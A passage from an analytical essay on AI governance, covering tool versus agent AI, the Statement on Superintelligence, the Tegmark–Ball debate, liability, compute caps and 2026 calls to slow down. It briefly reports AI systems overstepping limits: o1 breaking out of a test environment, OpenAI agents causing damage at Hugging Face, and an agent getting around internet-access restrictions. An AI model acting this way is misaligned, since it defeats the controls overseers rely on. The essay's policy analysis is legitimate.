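Suleyman's leading example, medicine, is an awkward one for him. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* points out that GPT-5 by itself was nearly as accurate as Microsoft's full diagnostic system. Nearly all of the system's diagnostic ability therefore came from a model that can also write software and draft contracts. The product is medical because of how Microsoft uses the model, and somebody else could use the same model for another purpose.

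Microsoft can still limit what the system does. UA.News reports a planned test at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The system will have very little autonomy in the test. But the test's design sets this limit, so a hospital that later wanted to save time could let the system order scans by itself without changing the model.

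Punto Informatico also reports that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic are developing a healthcare foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many uses, and expect to release it in 2027. The project may show how far medical skill can be separated from general ability. Complete separation seems unlikely, because a doctor has to understand patients as well as diseases. In the case of the man who had drunk hand sanitiser, it helped to know what someone in alcohol withdrawal might do in a hospital ward.

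AlphaFold and the AI that read mammograms in the Swedish trial show that some valuable systems can be narrow. Both receive one kind of input and produce one kind of answer, and researchers had plenty of examples to train them on. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. He accepts that a car needs broad knowledge of the world to drive safely, even though driving looks like a similarly narrow task. For example, a good driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to run after it.

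He suggests that developers compromise by using half of a fixed computing budget for general training and half for training in one field. The resulting model might be nearly as good as a person at most things and far better in that field. This sounds plausible and could preserve much of the benefit, but it would be a general model with a specialty rather than a narrow system.

Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping at tools. He argues that physicists need better instruments more than they need replacements. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts partly support him, since the model worked on problems people had given it. He admits that cures for some diseases would take longer, but says nearly everyone could still enjoy the rewards of AGI if people waited until it was safe. That is too optimistic if the wait is long, because more than 1.2 billion people would die in 20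 years at the present rate. Better medical tools would save some of them, but how many is one of the most important unknowns in the proposal.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Holden Karnofsky, who helped popularise the idea of tool AI in the early 2010s, used Google Maps as his example. The program calculates the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent would calculate the route and then drive it. Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave the action to people as long as they keep it separate from the calculation.

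Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that people want to be driven to their destination rather than given directions. Drexler expected narrow tools to win in the market, but Gwern thinks agents will replace them because agents are more useful and more intelligent.

The economic part of this argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people account for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, no improvement in the machine can make the process more than $1/h$ times as fast. Suppose an AI spends ten minutes on an insurance claim and an employee spends another ten checking the result. Making the AI ten times faster cuts the total from 20 minutes to 11, and the employee's check takes more than 90% of that. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't bring the total below ten minutes. Removing the employee therefore becomes more tempting as the AI improves.

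The employee may also stop being useful. Gwern describes how people and chess programs used to play as teams, with the person choosing between the moves the program suggested. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the person on the opposing team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking the wrong move.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results. In general, a system that can choose what to study next will learn faster than one that has to use whatever data people give it. And because an agent can always just answer questions, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

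This part is less convincing as an argument about danger, because "actions" here covers very different things. When AlphaGo plays itself, or an image program selects which corner of a picture to examine, nothing changes outside the computer. A system could learn in these ways without permission to send an email. The argument is stronger where learning requires real experiments. An AI that ran its own chemistry laboratory would probably learn faster than one that had to wait for chemists.

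*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that developers may not be able to keep AIs as tools, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a test that wasn't working.

Gwern accepts that law and the fear of disaster could slow the change, though the commercial pressure would remain. Laws can withstand such pressure for a long time. Airlines would save money if one pilot could fly a large passenger plane, but aviation authorities still require two. It helps that competing airlines must follow the same rule, and any rule that kept AI systems as tools would probably have to apply to competitors too.

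### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for such a rule is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. It has more than 71,000 signatures, according to its website. Hardin's press release presents AI tools as the alternative, so the statement assumes that people can have the tools without superintelligence.

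Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. People signed for very different reasons. Tegmark said that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of America's Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw a loss of control as a threat to national security. Others feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders were concerned about human dignity.

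The institute had also issued an open letter in March 2023 asking companies to pause their largest training projects for six months. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* includes the letter in a history of such appeals. The newer statement is narrower, since it would leave most AI alone, but it sets no end date.

### Tegmark and Ball on a ban

In late 2025 Tegmark debated the statement with Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (transcript in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Like Kaplan, Ball mainly objected that a law would have to define superintelligence and would probably ban useful things by mistake. He imagined a system that had solved the major open problems in mathematics, greatly sped up several sciences, and surpassed everyone at law and programming. He expected such a system by about 2030 and didn't think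 it would necessarily be dangerous.

Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. Before releasing a system, companies would have to convince independent experts that the system met safety standards, as drug companies do with new drugs. For a very powerful system, one standard would be that people could keep it under control. He said regulators already ask the builders of a nuclear reactor to calculate the risk of a meltdown and let them choose how to reduce it.

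His main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed more than a hundred thousand American babies, but the usual estimate is a little over 10,000 babies worldwide. Very few were American, because the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug. The real history is better evidence for testing products before release than his version is.

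Ball thought the comparison failed for other reasons. Regulators approve an aircraft by checking specific properties of its parts, such as the metal in an engine, and nobody has a similar list of checks for a system that can do almost anything. He also thought rules can preserve old assumptions, and complained that the FDA's large trials suit drugs that work in much the same way for everyone and so hold back treatments designed for one patient's cancer.

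He also expected other groups to use the regulator for their own purposes. A panel that voted only on whether a model would take over the world wouldn't worry him much, but he thought it would soon have to consider lost jobs too and would block good systems. This political worry is realistic, but it's a better argument for giving the regulator a narrow task than for having no regulator. Tegmark said he would be happy to start by requiring only that a company make a good case that its system wouldn't overthrow the government.

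Ball noticed that Tegmark had said little in defence of an outright ban. But if nobody can yet show that people could control a superintelligence, a law requiring companies to show it would have much the same effect as a ban. That effect would end automatically once a company met the standard. The statement goes further by also demanding public support, which drug companies don't need before they sell a medicine.

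Testing is a harder problem for Tegmark's approach. Ball pointed out that researchers may have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe. A drug trial can begin with a small dose in a few volunteers, but the nearest equivalent for AI is a weaker model, which may behave differently. If only one approved group could do the research, that group would have a monopoly. Ball fears tyranny more than any other danger from AI, and he thinks licensing could make it more likely.

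The two men also disagreed about the danger. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that killed large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark thought people were more than 90% likely to lose control if governments did nothing. He cited a calculation he did with three students, in which a popular method of supervising superintelligence failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. That figure applies to one method under one set of assumptions, so it isn't an estimate of the overall risk. Ball offered no calculation, only his suspicion that companies wouldn't release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Even if he is right, a model can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face the following summer.

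Ball accepts some regulation, but he wanted rules to follow from experience. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". This approach has worked for most technologies, including cars, which became common long before seat belts did. Tegmark answered that some mistakes leave nobody able to react.

### Where a law could draw the line

Aguirre would begin with liability, because courts could apply it sooner than a new agency could write detailed rules. Developers of a system that combined autonomy, generality and intelligence would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had been careful. A company could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it. Removing the human would then save wages but increase the company's legal risk, which would counter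 the pressure Gwern describes.

Liability is a limited deterrent because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a one in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic that does $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. Liability would give it about a hundredth of the incentive it should have to be careful. Tegmark pointed out that if everyone died, there would be nobody to pay. Aguirre accepts that liability isn't enough for the largest risks, and would add licences, personal criminal liability in some cases, and a limit on computing.

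He proposed an initial cap of $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations on the total computing used to produce any model, which was more than anyone had used by March 2025. Computing is easier to police than software because one company, TSMC, manufactures most of the best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips could also be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a new licence code. Timing a chip's reply to a signal from a monitoring station could show roughly where it is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away.

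But the same amount of computing achieves more each year as methods improve. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the computing needed for large general models fell at that rate, after five years a company could train a model under the cap that would once have needed about 100 times as much computing. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and eventually it might cover ordinary computers.

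A cap also limits a model's size rather than its freedom to act. Inspectors might notice a data centre training an enormous model, but they would find it much harder to discover that a company abroad had given an existing model access to its bank accounts. Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that people can't easily turn into an agent. A treaty could therefore probably do more to delay superintelligence than to stop people from turning today's general models into agents.

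Any treaty would need China's participation. Ball doubted that countries would cooperate, while Tegmark argued that the Chinese Communist Party would never permit a machine that might overthrow it. *Superintelligence development* (2026), a China Daily interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives Tegmark's view some support. Zeng said it was "better to slow down a bit" and build a foundation for safety. He wanted an international body to coordinate the governance of AI, and said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. The newspaper noted that Zeng's views weren't necessarily its own, and they don't commit the Chinese government.

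Zeng's account also illustrates Ball's worry about definitions. Zeng thinks superintelligence would be conscious, which Bostrom's definition doesn't require. He hopes it could develop empathy and moral intuition, whereas Aguirre wants to avoid building such a being for now. Zeng and Aguirre could support the same pause but disagree about its purpose.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 some of the pressure to slow down came from within the AI industry. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Employees of AI companies also called for a slower pace in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

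These differ from a demand to stop at tools, because a company can pace its work and still intend to build superintelligence. Microsoft's plans show a similar tension. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) announced seven new models and said his team was building a "superintelligence lab". He expected the computing used to train frontier models to grow a thousandfold in three years, growth that Aguirre's cap is meant to prevent.

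OpenAI briefly restricted its models' autonomy in particular. After one of its agents got around limits on internet access in September, the company said it would pause most work in which its most capable models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported. A company can therefore stop running agents when it is worried enough, but OpenAI's pause was voluntary, and the company could choose when to end it.

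Governments mostly relied on promises and talks. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Neither agreement prohibits building superintelligence, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI went ahead with their November releases.
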